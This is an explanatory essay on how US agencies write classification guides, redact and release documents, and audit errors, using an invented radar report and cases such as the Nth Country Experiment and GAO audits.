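The Energy Department's nuclear guides follow different rules from the military ones. Restricted Data, for example, has no expiry date, so a nuclear topic does not need one. Most of these guides are not public, but the department has published many of the topics it declassified. *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists them by subject and stays as close as possible to the original wording. Each is numbered by year and order, so 49-2 is the second declassification action of 1949. The first entry declassifies whatever falls within the scope of the Smyth Report.

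Many topics declassify a "fact" and very little else. For example, the list's overview includes the "fact of use of safety features" that make nuclear weapons accidents less likely or less serious. An author can therefore tell the public that American weapons have such features, which matters to anyone living near a base. This line doesn't declassify the design of the features in any particular weapon.

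The narrowest disclosure about a topic is that the government is interested in it. As of 1955, the government had declassified only its interest in controlled fusion reactors and where the work was done. Four years later it declassified the whole program.

Other topics declassify a subject only within limits. For example, the total amounts of nuclear material the department holds are open as long as they don't reveal the size or details of the weapons stockpile. This wording is short, but it leaves the reviewer to work out what a total would reveal, and two reviewers may disagree. Some older topics list exceptions in italics, many of which the government later declassified too. A topic can also include a date. An index kept by the Federation of American Scientists includes a notice that declassified the number of deployed strategic warheads as of December 31, 2003. Reviewers could release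 that figure without deciding whether to release the next year's.

"The fact that" works well for introducing a fact that isn't secret, but using it for a secret raises the difficulty Manley saw in the first guide. Line 3 reveals little because it names a quantity, the greatest detection distance, without giving its value. But suppose the radar can't detect drones over water. The clearest topic would be "the fact that the radar cannot detect drones over water", and anyone who read that line would learn the secret. The official can either classify the guide or write something vaguer, such as "the effect of terrain on detection", and accept that some users will misunderstand it.

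A list of open topics can't replace a guide. A notice at the front of the department's list tells readers not to use it to declassify documents without specific authorization. The overview authorizes trained declassifiers to do so, but only as a last resort where no other guidance exists, because the list lacks the context that guides contain. The department also publishes a book of nuclear key words to help reviewers at other agencies notice that a document may contain nuclear secrets. The book's web page, the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2026), says the book won't help anyone determine what is classified, so a reviewer who finds a key word still needs the guide.

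### Who may read a guide

As a rule, the Department of Defense does not authorize the public release of even unclassified guides. It lets officials control them as controlled unclassified information (CUI) because their contents, taken together, may identify critical information. The form for registering a guide, *DoD Security Classification Guide Data Elements* (2023), offers distribution statements B to F but not A, which permits public release. The titles of some guides are also classified.

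The radar table shows why officials worry. Although it omits the number 31, an opponent who read it would learn that the measured range is worth protecting and the border figures are worth collecting. They would also learn that the Army protects the older model's range at a higher level, which might prompt someone to ask why.

This secrecy can also hide decisions to release information. For decades, news that a nuclear fact had been declassified usually went only to the classification officers who needed it. The Department of Energy published its first list of these decisions in 1994, partly because it thought many people didn't know about them, and most of the documents recording them were still classified because of their other contents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* recounts that the department later marked the 2002 edition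 of the list "Official Use Only" and released it only after the Federation filed a Freedom of Information Act request.

Someone who receives a document with a paragraph missing therefore usually can't look up the line that justified removing it, or judge whether that line made sense. The Department of Defense publishes an unclassified summary of its five-yearly review of guides, but the summary mostly contains counts and descriptions of procedure. The risk may not require this much secrecy. Lines 1 and 2 of the radar table could go on a public website, and the Energy Department's list shows that an agency can publish hundreds of open topics without publishing the closed ones.

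### Guides that software can read

A user with a paper guide has to find the right guide and then the right line. At the end of the 2022 review, the Department of Defense had 1,810 guides. It kept 1,591 of them electronically, but only 202 were machine-readable, meaning a program could pick out a topic and its level instead of just displaying the page. The department's tools for marking classified material worked on emails but not on documents.

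Under the 2025 manual, officials should supply at least one spreadsheet workbook with everything a user needs to reach a decision, including the tables and the rules on compilation. The workbook has to match the written guide and can't add to it. The ban on ranges is even more useful in a workbook, because a program can mark a paragraph from an entry like "Confidential", but a person has to choose the level if the entry is "Unclassified to Secret".

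Some agencies already had search tools. NGA's staff can search its combined guide by key word and propose changes to a line, which the agency can make in weeks or months rather than years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency built a tool that searches all its guides at once. More ambitious projects followed in 2026. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October on a plan to use AI in managing classification, which officials presented as a fix for the "dysfunction" of outdated procedures. *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported in November on a system intended to help with the department's growing volume of classified material.

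Searching is the easier part of the job. A program that looks for "range" will find line 3, but it may miss a sentence in a trial report such as "the crew heard nothing from the radar until the drone had flown nine kilometers from its launch point". That sentence reveals the range to anyone who knows where the launch point was. A more capable AI system might catch it if it also knew the launch point.

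Software also works better with a few large guides than with many small ones that contradict each other. The National Security Agency set out to merge 150 guides, containing 3,500 decisions, into four. The Navy began planning guides for whole areas of technology instead of single programs.

The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started a classification guide for AI in 2019 but later concluded that a single guide for all the department's AI work wasn't feasible. The projects were too varied and the technology was changing too fast, so keeping the guide current would have taken a great deal of work and slowed development. Also, what an AI system can do, or even the fact that it exists, doesn't necessarily correspond to its data or algorithms, so deciding how to classify the data and algorithms may not settle how to classify the system. The center recommended a shared set of principles,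 with the guides for individual programs specifying what to classify.

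## Turning a protected report into a public one

The Army has tested the invented radar, and an engineer has written a report on the trial for readers with security clearances. The Army now wants a version that anyone can read. One reviewer compares the report with the classification guide and proposes cuts, and a second reviewer checks them. A separate office then decides whether the Army may publish what is left.

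For the first two steps, suppose the reviewers follow the Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), an order for the department's staff and contractors. It gives more detail on how to remove text than the Defense Department's release rules do, including what kind of pencil to use.

### Matching paragraphs to the guide

Each paragraph of an ordinary classified defense document carries a mark for the most sensitive fact in it, such as U for unclassified or C for Confidential. Here are six paragraphs from the trial report, with the lines of the radar guide that apply:

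| | Trial report | Guide line | Mark | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Army tested the radar at its desert range from May 4 to May 6. | 1 | U | Unchanged |
| 2 | The radar detected a small drone at 31 kilometers in seven of nine trials, against a requirement of 20. | 2 and 3 | C | "The radar met its requirement to detect small drones at 20 kilometers." |
| 3 | In those seven trials, the crew heard nothing from the radar until the drone had flown nine kilometers. | 3, because of paragraph 4 | C | Deleted |
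| 4 | The drones took off from the old fire tower, 40 kilometers north of the radar, and flew straight toward it. | 3, because of paragraph 3 | C | Unchanged |
| 5 | Both failures came in heavy rain. | None | Undecided | Undecided |
| 6 | The supplier's drawing, attached, shows where engineers fixed sensors to the antenna mount. | 5 | CUI | Removed before release |

Paragraph 2 combines an open fact with a protected one, so it gets the higher mark. A reviewer who removed everything marked C would also remove the fact that the radar passed. The guide's agreed "Unclassified" statement keeps that fact in the public report.

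Paragraphs 3 and 4 are harmless separately, but anyone who has both can subtract 9 from 40. The Department of Energy calls this classification by association. If a document has paragraph marks, each of the associated paragraphs must carry the mark of the combination. The department uses "compilation" only for a large number of similar items that become sensitive through their selection, arrangement or completeness. By these definitions, the border figures in line 6 of the radar guide would be an association.

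The reviewer should remove paragraph 3, because anyone who watched the trial could find the fire tower on a map. Paragraph 4 can stay. It still suggests that the testers expected a range under 40 kilometers, but an opponent who had read the foreign brochures would already have guessed that.

No line in the guide covers paragraph 5, because the official wrote the guide before the trial, when nobody knew that rain would matter. Tests often produce facts that nobody anticipated. The reviewer has no authority to decide, so must ask. For nuclear information, the Code of Federal Regulations gives the director of the Office of Classification 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers the information and, if it doesn't, 90 days in all to announce a decision. Until then, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret.

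Nuclear reviewers may also start with less information. The rules require a mark on the title of a document that contains Restricted Data, but not on its paragraphs. A reviewer may therefore receive a report stamped Secret on every page, with nothing to show which sentences made it Secret.

### Taking the text out

At the Energy Department, authority to declassify a document is harder to get than authority to classify one. A local classification officer can appoint derivative classifiers, who decide whether documents contain protected information. Headquarters appoints derivative declassifiers, who need a relevant degree or work experience and take an examination with practical exercises.

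Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a derivative classifier may take marked nuclear secrets out of an agency's own report so that colleagues can use it, as long as an authorized person checks the result. The same classifier may not do this for the public. Only specially authorized officials may identify the passages that have to come out before publication. (These regulations now have an end date of their own. Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), they expire five years after July 13, 2026, unless the department extends them.)

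Two people who know the subject must review any classified document the department is preparing to release in redacted form. Either kind of official may do the first review, but a derivative declassifier must do the second. The first reviewer brackets each protected passage. On paper, the brackets must be in erasable pencil so that the two reviewers can easily settle their differences.

Reviewers must make the brackets wide enough that nobody can reconstruct the missing information from the words around it. The brackets may include nearby unclassified text when necessary, but reviewers must leave in any other unclassified text that can be separated, so they can't remove a whole page to be safe.

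Another person then prepares the public copy. For a paper document, the steps are:

1. Copy the bracketed version and physically cut the bracketed passages out of the copy.
2. Destroy the cuttings as classified waste.
3. Draw a line through markings that no longer apply, and photocopy the pages.
4. If a member of the public requested the document, show how much is missing at each place, where that is technically feasible.
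5. Label the result as a redacted version, with a new report number if the original had one.
6. Have somebody else compare it with the bracketed version.

If the office wants an electronic file, it scans the redacted paper. The scan can't contain the removed text, because that text is no longer on the paper. The order also lets the office use redaction software to produce the paper version.

The reviewers approve a particular text, so later changes can undo their work. UCOR, a contractor at Oak Ridge, reminds its employees that adding information to a reviewed document creates a new document, which needs another review. If a press officer adds an opening paragraph about the range of the Army's new radar, the report has to go back for review.

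### Why a declassified report may still be unreleasable

Apart from the open question about rain, the radar report now contains nothing Confidential, but it still contains the supplier's drawing, which is controlled unclassified information. A classification reviewer looks for information whose release would damage national security, but other laws protect trade secrets, personal details and export-controlled technical data. So the Energy Department has its staff search requested documents for both classified information and unclassified information that is exempt from release.

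A document can also contain more than one kind of secret. The U.S. Code's *Classified Information* requires the Secretary of Energy to have any department document containing national security information checked for Restricted Data before it is declassified or released. Restricted Data covers nuclear secrets, which have no expiry date, so a document may still contain them after all its ordinary secrets have expired.

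At the Defense Department, the report next goes to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. The department's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) sets the general policy that the department should give the public and Congress accurate and timely information, and limit release only as far as national security or another legitimate government interest requires. Its *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014), since amended, sets out the procedure.

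The office must review a document if, for example, it could attract national interest, affects foreign relations, or contains technical data that may be militarily critical and has not yet been approved for distribution. The radar report meets the last condition. The Army program first does its own check of the report, including whether it would reveal something when combined with information already public. A government employee then signs the request, because contractors are not allowed to.

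The office accepts only the complete final text, and an abstract published in advance needs its own clearance. Under the 2014 text, authors submit a speech at least five working days ahead, an ordinary article ten, a technical paper fifteen and a book thirty. The review can end in four ways:

- **Cleared.** The program may publish the text.
- **Cleared with recommendations.** The reviewers suggest changes, such as corrections of obvious errors, and the author may ignore them.
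- **Cleared as amended.** Red brackets show what the author must delete. The reviewers supply alternative wording where they can and sometimes require an addition. An author who doesn't make the changes loses the clearance.
- **Not cleared.** The program may not publish.

The program that wrote the report has 60 days to appeal a refusal or a required change. If the report is cleared, the program is still responsible for releasing it.

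Besides checking for protected information, the office checks whether a document conflicts with the established policies and programs of the department or the government. A report with no secrets in it could still fail this policy review. The four outcomes don't distinguish between the two reviews, so an outsider who saw "not cleared" couldn't tell whether the document contained protected information or only conflicted with policy.

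The Department of Defense has relaxed its policy review for two groups whose independence matters. Students and faculty at military schools may criticize official policy in public as long as they describe it accurately, disclose nothing protected and don't jeopardize the department's interests. The department exempts its Inspector General from the policy review "as an independent and objective component", though the Inspector General may still submit work for a security check. An outside evaluator of AI models might reasonably want the same arrangement, with the developer checking a report for dangerous details but having no say in its conclusions.

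### Deleting or rewriting

Reviewers can often either black out a passage or replace it. A visible deletion shows readers that something is missing and roughly where. The surrounding text stays in the author's own words, so a historian can quote it and a critic can ask for the rest. The reviewer doesn't have to write anything new, so deletion is fairly quick and easy to check.

The main disadvantage of redaction is that the size of a gap can help readers guess what was removed. Suppose the trial report said "The radar missed its requirement in heavy rain", and a reviewer covered only the verb. A gap six letters long fits "missed" but is too long for "met". To prevent this, the reviewer can cover the whole sentence or make every gap the same size, but the second method conflicts with the Energy Department's rule about showing how much is missing.

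The position of a gap can be just as revealing. If a public table lists the bases that use the radar in alphabetical order and one name is missing between Fort Baker and Fort Carson, anyone with a list of forts can narrow it down to a few candidates. An opponent who saw a blank paragraph under the heading "Performance in bad weather" would know to try bad weather. When the Energy Department's reviewers write the number of the relevant guide topic beside a passage, they must put that number inside the brackets too, so that it is removed with the text.

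A deletion can also confirm something that has already leaked. Suppose a magazine has printed the figure of 31 kilometers. If the Army then publishes a report with a two-digit gap after the words "detected a small drone at", it has practically confirmed the magazine's figure. The Code of Federal Regulations likewise forbids people with access to nuclear secrets to confirm or expand on what they see in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the original publication. When even the existence of a document is a nuclear secret, officials may refuse to say whether it exists.

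Rewriting avoids most of these clues because it leaves no gap to measure. But whoever writes the replacement needs to understand both the radar and the guide. The new sentence is also a new claim, so a second reviewer has to check that it is true as well as safe to publish. "The radar reliably detects small drones" would reveal nothing about the range, but it would mislead readers about a radar that missed two of nine drones, both in the rain.

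An honest rewrite also needs a label saying that the text has been changed. Without one, readers can't tell, as with the unmarked cuts in the Smyth Report. The Energy Department requires a label on redacted documents, but its redaction procedure covers only the removal of text. The Defense Department's reviewers may supply substitute wording, and the 2014 instruction doesn't require the author to tell readers about the substitution.

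Authors can avoid much of this work by planning for publication. When it is important to give the public as much as possible, the nuclear regulation recommends putting the protected information in a classified addendum. The radar engineer could have put the distances and flight paths in an annex and written the main report without them. Reviewers would still have to check the main report, but they would have far less to cut. But the engineer would need the guide before starting to write.

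### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began a study, similar to today's AI uplift studies, of whether a country with no access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, the laboratory hired three physicists fresh out of school, who worked from open sources.

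The public finding is that a government that wanted nuclear weapons but had limited resources could develop a "credible" one, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. This short finding is useful to anyone thinking about how nuclear weapons might spread, but it gives almost no help to anyone trying to build one.

The physicists' report, dated December 1966, was classified Secret and contained Restricted Data, a category that can cover a weapon design even if it was derived from public material. A working selection of facts from the open literature can also be much more valuable than the same facts scattered through a library among mistakes and dead ends.

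The public knows the experiment mostly through *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, a shorter document edited by Frank (1967). Its title was unclassified, so a librarian could list it openly, and the released cover has stamps for a first and a second review. The government first released the summary in the 1990s, and the Archive drew wider attention to it with a press release in 2003. Reviewers left in the question, the approach and the general conclusion, but removed details of the design and much of the technical assessment of it.

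The deletions make it hard to judge whether the physicists succeeded. According to the Nuclear Museum, two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, believed they had, partly because civilian officials at their briefings were "stunned" and scientists were not surprised. But the summary also includes a critique of the design by two experts, F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain, which is so heavily redacted that readers can't tell what the objections were. The critics may have thought the bomb would fail, or that it would work less well than the physicists expected, and these possibilities have very different implications for policy.

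One rewritten sentence could have settled the matter, such as "The critics expected a smaller explosion but agreed that the design would work", if that was what they thought. It might have been too sensitive to publish, since a would-be bomb maker could learn from it that the general approach was sound, but the published conclusion had already revealed much of that. Because the reviewers kept the conclusion and deleted most of the criticism, the public had no good way to judge how firm the conclusion was.

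The longer report shows how slow a full review can be. In correspondence published as MuckRock's *UCRL-50239*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, told a requester that it had found the document. It warned that the declassification review would not be finished for "quite a long time" and offered the public summary instead. Releasing an already cleared summary takes much less work than reviewing a long report, which two experts have to read line by line.

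### The dispute over spent nuclear fuel

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study whether terrorists could cause a large release of radioactive material from the used fuel that nuclear power plants keep in pools of water and in dry casks. The Academies' committee finished a classified report in 2004, but the public version did not appear until April 2005, after a long argument with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over what could be made public.

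The commission, which regulates the plants and had helped pay for the study, disagreed with some of the committee's conclusions. In March 2005, it sent Congress an unclassified response to the recommendations, so outsiders could read its objections before the public version of the report was out. Academies officials complained that the response did not give a full picture of the committee's views.

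The public version, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, is a good example of careful sanitization. In a note to readers, the Academies explained that the committee had kept all the findings and recommendations of the classified report, slightly rewording some, and had removed details that might help terrorists exploit a weakness. Readers could still learn that an attack that drained a pool might, under some conditions, start a fire and release large quantities of radioactive material, and that the committee wanted the commission to consider rearranging the fuel and installing water sprays.

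The committee had also found that restrictions on sharing the government's analyses were slowing work on the vulnerabilities, partly because the companies that ran the plants could not see the analyses. A reviewer who thought only about what a terrorist might learn would have missed this harm to safety.

The commission belonged in the review because it knew the plants well and had a duty to protect information about their weak points. But it was also the subject of the criticism, so outsiders had reason to question any cut it requested. The Academies could argue against cuts because they were independent and had a reputation to defend. A small contractor that depended on the commission for its next job might have accepted the cuts.

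### How the GAO labels its public versions

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. An audited agency may decide that parts of a draft report are too sensitive to publish. The GAO then issues a restricted report for officials and members of Congress authorized to see it, and often releases a public version later.

Auditors normally open the public version by stating that they issued a sensitive report earlier, naming the agency that judged the information sensitive, and describing the kind of information they left out, such as details of particular security weaknesses. They usually add that the public version is more limited but has the same objectives and methods as the sensitive one.

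A note describing what was omitted takes only a few sentences. Without it, a reader who finds two thin paragraphs on airport checkpoints might conclude that the auditors hardly looked at the checkpoints. The note also helps a congressional aide decide whether to ask for the restricted version. It works for rewritten passages as well as deleted ones, because it describes the omission without referring to a gap on the page.

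Unlike the Academies' statement, the standard wording doesn't say whether the public report's conclusions match those of the full report. Two reports can have the same objectives and methods but different findings if reviewers have removed a finding from one of them. The radar engineer could combine the two approaches by writing, "This version omits measured distances, details of the drones' flights and a supplier's drawing. The objectives and methods are the same as in the full report, and so are the conclusions."

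Whether the last clause is honest depends on paragraph 5. If the official decides that the public may know about the failures in heavy rain, the note is accurate. If the official protects that information, readers of the public version will think better of the radar than readers of the full report, and the engineer has to change the note. It could say that the public version leaves out a finding about the conditions in which the radar works. An opponent would learn a little from that, but less than if the note mentioned rain.

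## How guides and reviewers go wrong

A reviewer can release a fact that could do harm, or withhold one that couldn't. The guide may also be wrong, out of date, or so vague that two careful people apply it differently. American auditors have counted some of these errors, but their results depend heavily on which documents they looked at and who decided what counted as an error.

### Two audits from 2006

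On June 30, 2006, the GAO released audits of the Energy and Defense Departments, both under the main title *Managing Sensitive Information*. The first reported that Energy inspectors had found 20 misclassified documents among 12,170 (0.16 percent). In the second, GAO questioned the classification of 29 of 111 Defense documents (26 percent).

| | Energy Department | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
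| Documents | 12,170, from 34 inspections between 2000 and 2005 | 111, which five offices under the Secretary of Defense classified between September 2003 and June 2005 |
| Who chose them | Inspectors at some sites; at others, site officials selected the files first | The GAO, which asked for everything the five offices had classified in that period |
| Who judged them | The department's own classification experts | Two GAO analysts, working separately with a 16-item checklist |
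| Result | 20 misclassified | 29 questionable |

The obvious explanation is that the Energy Department had better guides and better-trained people. It had more than 300 guides. About 4,600 people there could classify documents, but only in fields they knew, and they had to be trained first and requalify every three years. At the Defense Department, more than 1.8 million people held clearances and could potentially classify documents. The GAO examined 19 Defense organizations and found that eight left basic principles out of their training and 14 didn't test whether anyone had understood it.

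Defense guides were also hard to find. Seventeen of the organizations estimated they had more than 2,200 guides between them. The central library, which was supposed to hold all the department's guides, had about 1,400, and its staff couldn't say which ones were missing.

An author without a guide might copy the classification markings from an older document on the same subject, along with any mistakes in them. The Energy Department bans this for nuclear secrets. For other secrets, it allows copying only when the information belongs to another agency or a foreign government and no guide covers it.

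This makes it plausible that the Energy Department made fewer errors, but the two audits measured different things. The GAO only *questioned* the 29 Defense documents. Three of the five offices replied, addressing 17 of the documents. In 13 of those, the GAO had doubted that all the information marked secret needed to be. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential. So the offices admitted six errors in 111 documents, or about 5 percent. The true figure may be higher, since two offices never answered and the others had a reason to defend their work.

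The Energy Department's average also combines very different error rates. At the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and the two Sandia sites), inspectors found 10 errors in 1,032 documents, or about 1 percent. At all other sites, they found 10 in 11,138, or 0.09 percent. The laboratories write much of the new technical work on weapons, which is probably harder to classify than a field office's files. Comparing 5 percent with the laboratories' 1 percent still favors the Energy Department, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

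Some errors could show up in only one of the audits. Documents containing nuclear secrets don't need paragraph marks, so a harmless paragraph inside a Secret report doesn't count as a mistake. The paragraph marks in a Defense document give its author many more chances to make mistakes. In ten cases, the GAO objected that a document seemed to treat similar information inconsistently, which is much harder to notice without paragraph marks.

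The reviews also had different judges. The Energy Department's inspectors came from the office that wrote the guides and trained the classifiers. They checked whether sites followed the department's policies, so a document correctly classified under an overly strict guide would probably pass. The GAO did not review any Energy documents because it could not find people outside the department with enough technical knowledge. For the Defense documents, it checked whether the information met the president's criteria for classification and searched official websites to see whether the government had already treated the same facts as public.

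Even the Energy Department's experts sometimes disagreed. Inspectors first counted two documents as errors at the Kansas City Plant, which makes weapon parts. The plant appealed, and the department decided that neither was misclassified.

The choice of documents may also have mattered. Inspectors at Los Alamos could pull files from the shelves themselves, except for two especially sensitive kinds, and they found five errors in 449 documents. At a service center in Albuquerque, they chose from files that site officials had already selected, and found no errors in 840 documents. The two sites do different work, so the difference in error rates doesn't prove that officials hid anything. But the inspection reports didn't describe how the documents were chosen, and the department had no complete inventory to draw a random sample from.

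In most of the 20 errors, the document was given the wrong classification level or category but was still kept from the public. Errors in documents marked unclassified are more worrying for anyone deciding what to publish. Inspectors at Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico site looked at just over 300 documents that their authors had marked unclassified and found three that contained classified information. One of the three, which contained information about nuclear weapons, was in the Los Alamos technical library.

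### Later checks at the Defense Department

In 2004, a senior Defense official gave Congress an estimate that perhaps half of the department's information was overclassified, including information classified only one level too high. Almost a decade later, the department's Inspector General examined 220 documents and found that 23, or about 10 percent, were misclassified or overclassified (*DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*, 2013).

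The same review found some kind of discrepancy in 70 percent of the documents, and an error in every email. Many of these were faults in the marking. More than half the documents had a problem in the block of text that records who classified the document and when secrecy ends. The GAO had seen the same pattern in 2006, when 93 of its 111 documents had at least one marking error. (Its summary page gives 92.)

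These high rates don't mean that officials were hiding the wrong facts in most documents, since a report can protect the right paragraph but omit the date of the guide it relied on. Marking errors still cause trouble later, because if a document doesn't show who classified it, a reader who thinks the decision was wrong may not know whom to ask.

The Inspector General also surveyed people who classify documents. More than 60 percent had seen similar information classified at different levels, and most of those had responded by using the higher level. If other authors then copy the higher marking, a single cautious decision can affect documents for years.

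The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the Inspector General's review superficial and complained that it mostly examined how officials classify information rather than whether the information deserved protection. The article also pointed out that there is no generally accepted definition of overclassification. The review defined it as classifying information that fails one or more of the president's standards, a definition taken from the government's oversight office. But the standards require an official to judge how much damage disclosure would do, so a reviewer without a strong opinion about the damage can check little except the paperwork.

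The Inspector General's findings about the guides are hard to reconcile. In 2013, reviewers looked at 254 guides from the department's online library and found that they gave valid reasons for secrecy and consistently specified when it should end. In 2022, auditors found that most of the guides they examined were missing classification levels and more than half were missing reasons. The guides may have gotten worse, officials who file guides in the library may maintain them better than others do, or the later auditors may have applied the requirements more strictly.

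The Defense Department was slow to fix these problems. By December 2016, it had fully carried out only two of the 13 recommendations from 2013 and partly carried out the rest, according to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016). Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reported that the Inspector General's top recommendation in 2022 was still as basic as having each part of the department account for all its guides and review them immediately.

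### The newest government-wide figures

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which Leonard and Bradley once directed, inspects classification programs across the government. In the year to September 2024, its inspectors reviewed nine guides from the Commerce and State Departments and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency line by line. Eight were deficient, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Two didn't give a classification level for each piece of information. Three either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the user.

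ISOO also examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common was a missing list of sources. The report doesn't give the number of documents that protected the wrong information, so the 34 percent can't be compared with the 10 percent from 2013. Four of the agencies mostly used other agencies' secrets and had many derivatively classified documents but few or no originally classified ones, so the 34 percent mostly reflects how people applied existing decisions. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most turned out to be replies to emails or forwarded copies.

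At another agency, the guide met all the requirements, but none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew it existed, a problem that an audit of guides alone would have missed.

### What the appeals panel overturns

A member of the public can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses and then rejects an appeal, the person can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from several departments, the National Archives and the White House, so the agency that refused does not make the final decision.

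In fiscal year 2024, ISOO reports, the panel decided 14 appeals involving 33 documents:

| Decision | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 140 |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 258 |
| Agency's decision upheld | 7 | 38 |

The panel overruled the agency, at least in part, on 26 of 33 documents (79 percent). One appeal concerned Kennedy Library papers about American involvement in Laos in 1961. They had been entirely secret, and the panel released all of them.

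The 79 percent rate shows that officials from other agencies often disagree with a disputed refusal when they review it, but it doesn't mean that agencies misjudge 79 percent of what they withhold. People appeal when they think they have a good chance. *Unlocking History*, an article on the legal research site LLRX, describes how a small group of researchers dominates the process. These researchers probably know which refusals look weak. The documents are also often decades old, so an agency's decision may have been right when it was made and wrong by the time the panel saw it.

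The panel is also very slow. It received 34 new appeals that year, decided 14 and closed another 44 for administrative reasons. That reduced the backlog by 24, to about 1,200, which would take 50 years to clear at the same pace. At present, an agency can lose an appeal about one document and keep withholding the same kind of fact in others unless someone corrects the guide. LLRX recommends making agencies treat the panel's decisions as precedents.

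### One document, two sets of deletions

Reviewers sometimes make different cuts in the same text. The National Security Archive has collected examples, including a 1975 sketch of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The government released it in full in 1999, but a later copy omitted details such as Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's longtime director, has also shown Congress two releases of one White House document. One was missing the middle and the other the top and bottom, so a reader with both could see the whole text. Blanton said a single experienced reviewer had made both sets of cuts within a couple of weeks.

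The Archive chose these cases because they are striking, so they can't show how often reviewers disagree. To measure that, an auditor would have to give the same documents to several reviewers working separately and compare their cuts. The GAO came closest in 2006, when its two analysts gave matching answers on more than 90 percent of checklist items. But the analysts were checking finished documents against a list, and some items concerned markings, where agreement should be easier than on what a sentence might reveal to an enemy.

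Disagreement between reviewers weakens secrecy as well as openness. Suppose two reviewers work independently on the same report, and each has a 90 percent chance of deleting a certain sentence. If the agency publishes both versions, the sentence has only an 81 percent chance of staying secret, because both reviewers must have deleted it. Publishing a third reviewer's version lowers the chance to 73 percent. A clear guide helps because it makes reviewers more likely to cut the same sentence, but if the guide is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

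### Deletions that don't delete

A reviewer can choose the right words to remove and still publish them by failing to delete them from the file. The usual mistake is to draw a black box over text in an electronic file. The words remain underneath, and anyone can copy them into another program. In 2009, the US Transportation Security Administration found that it had published an airport screening manual with this fault. The British Ministry of Defence did much the same in 2011 with a report on the safety of nuclear submarine reactors. Files can also contain text that doesn't appear on the page, such as earlier drafts, comments, or the spreadsheet behind a chart. The Energy Department avoids all of these problems by routinely cutting the text out of a paper copy and scanning what is left.

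### Stale and vague topics

Suppose that three years after the official finishes the radar guide, the Army prints the 31-kilometer range in a brochure to impress foreign buyers. Line 3 of the guide still lists the range as Confidential, so reviewers who follow it will go on deleting a number that anyone can read in the brochure. Because the guide requires each deletion, an inspector who only compares documents with the guide won't find any errors.

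An outdated guide can also lead a reviewer to release too much. If engineers give the radar a new way to track drones in rain, no line in the guide will cover it, and a reviewer may let the details through for that reason. No line covered the trial report's paragraph on failures in heavy rain either, but the reviewer stopped to ask about it, which a hurried reviewer might not have done.

Officials are supposed to review every guide at least once every five years. In 2006, the Navy and Air Force showed the GAO evidence that some guides had gone more than five years without review. The central library could not make officials send in new versions or report canceled guides, so a user might find an old guide there and have no way of knowing that a newer one existed.

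Vague topics make errors hard to count. If line 3 said only that "sensitive performance data" was Confidential, one engineer might delete the range and another might delete the radar's weight, and an auditor couldn't clearly say that either had broken the rule. A low error rate may therefore mean that people apply the guide well, or that the guide is too vague for auditors to identify errors.

### The review every five years

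Every five years, agencies carry out a fundamental classification guidance review, which is meant to catch bad topics in their guides. For the 2022 review, ISOO sent agencies a checklist for checking whether each piece of information should keep its classification level, whether it should stay classified for as long as planned, and whether the guide contained the required entries.

The Department of Energy (2022) checked 128 guides and found that 88 contained a total of 3,374 topics on ordinary national security information. The results didn't cover topics on nuclear secrets, which fall under the Atomic Energy Act and outside ISOO's authority. Each guide's primary author reviewed its topics, and working groups dealt with any problems.

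Very little changed:

- The department recommended canceling one guide and merged none.
- It recommended keeping 12 topics secret for longer, and none for a shorter time.
- It recommended adding an exemption from automatic declassification to six topics and removing one from two.

These changes affected at most 20 topics, or 0.6 percent. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, by contrast, removed most of the lines in its guides in 2017. It had many overlapping guides to merge, but it also gave the job to a large team. The Energy Department mostly asked authors to assess their own work.

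The small number of changes may be a good sign, because the department also revises guides between the five-yearly reviews. When officials make a new decision, they can issue a short bulletin and add it to the full guide later. Decisions to declassify usually start with a challenge from someone who uses the guide. If that system works well, a five-yearly review should find few problems. But a lenient author would also find few problems, and the published results fit both explanations.

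**Keystones.** The department also revised its list of keystones, which it defines as "tenets of classification that identify the specific information being protected". Many topics in a guide may protect the same fact. In the radar guide, lines 3, 4 and 6 all protect how close a drone can get before the radar detects it, which could be their keystone. A reviewer who knows the keystone can see why the number of radars on a border matters, even though it looks harmless.

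Keystones are part of a set of notes attached to each topic. The notes record the reason for the decision, the topic's earlier versions, and links to topics on the same or similar information in other guides. If the Army published the radar's range, an official could follow the links from line 3 to the other lines that protect the range and change them all together. Without links, someone would have to remember that line 6 also protects it.

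The review left out several measures that would show whether the guides work. Its checklist covered the number of guides canceled and durations changed, but not levels raised or lowered, or topics reworded for clarity. It also omitted how often people use each topic and whether they reach the right answer when they do.

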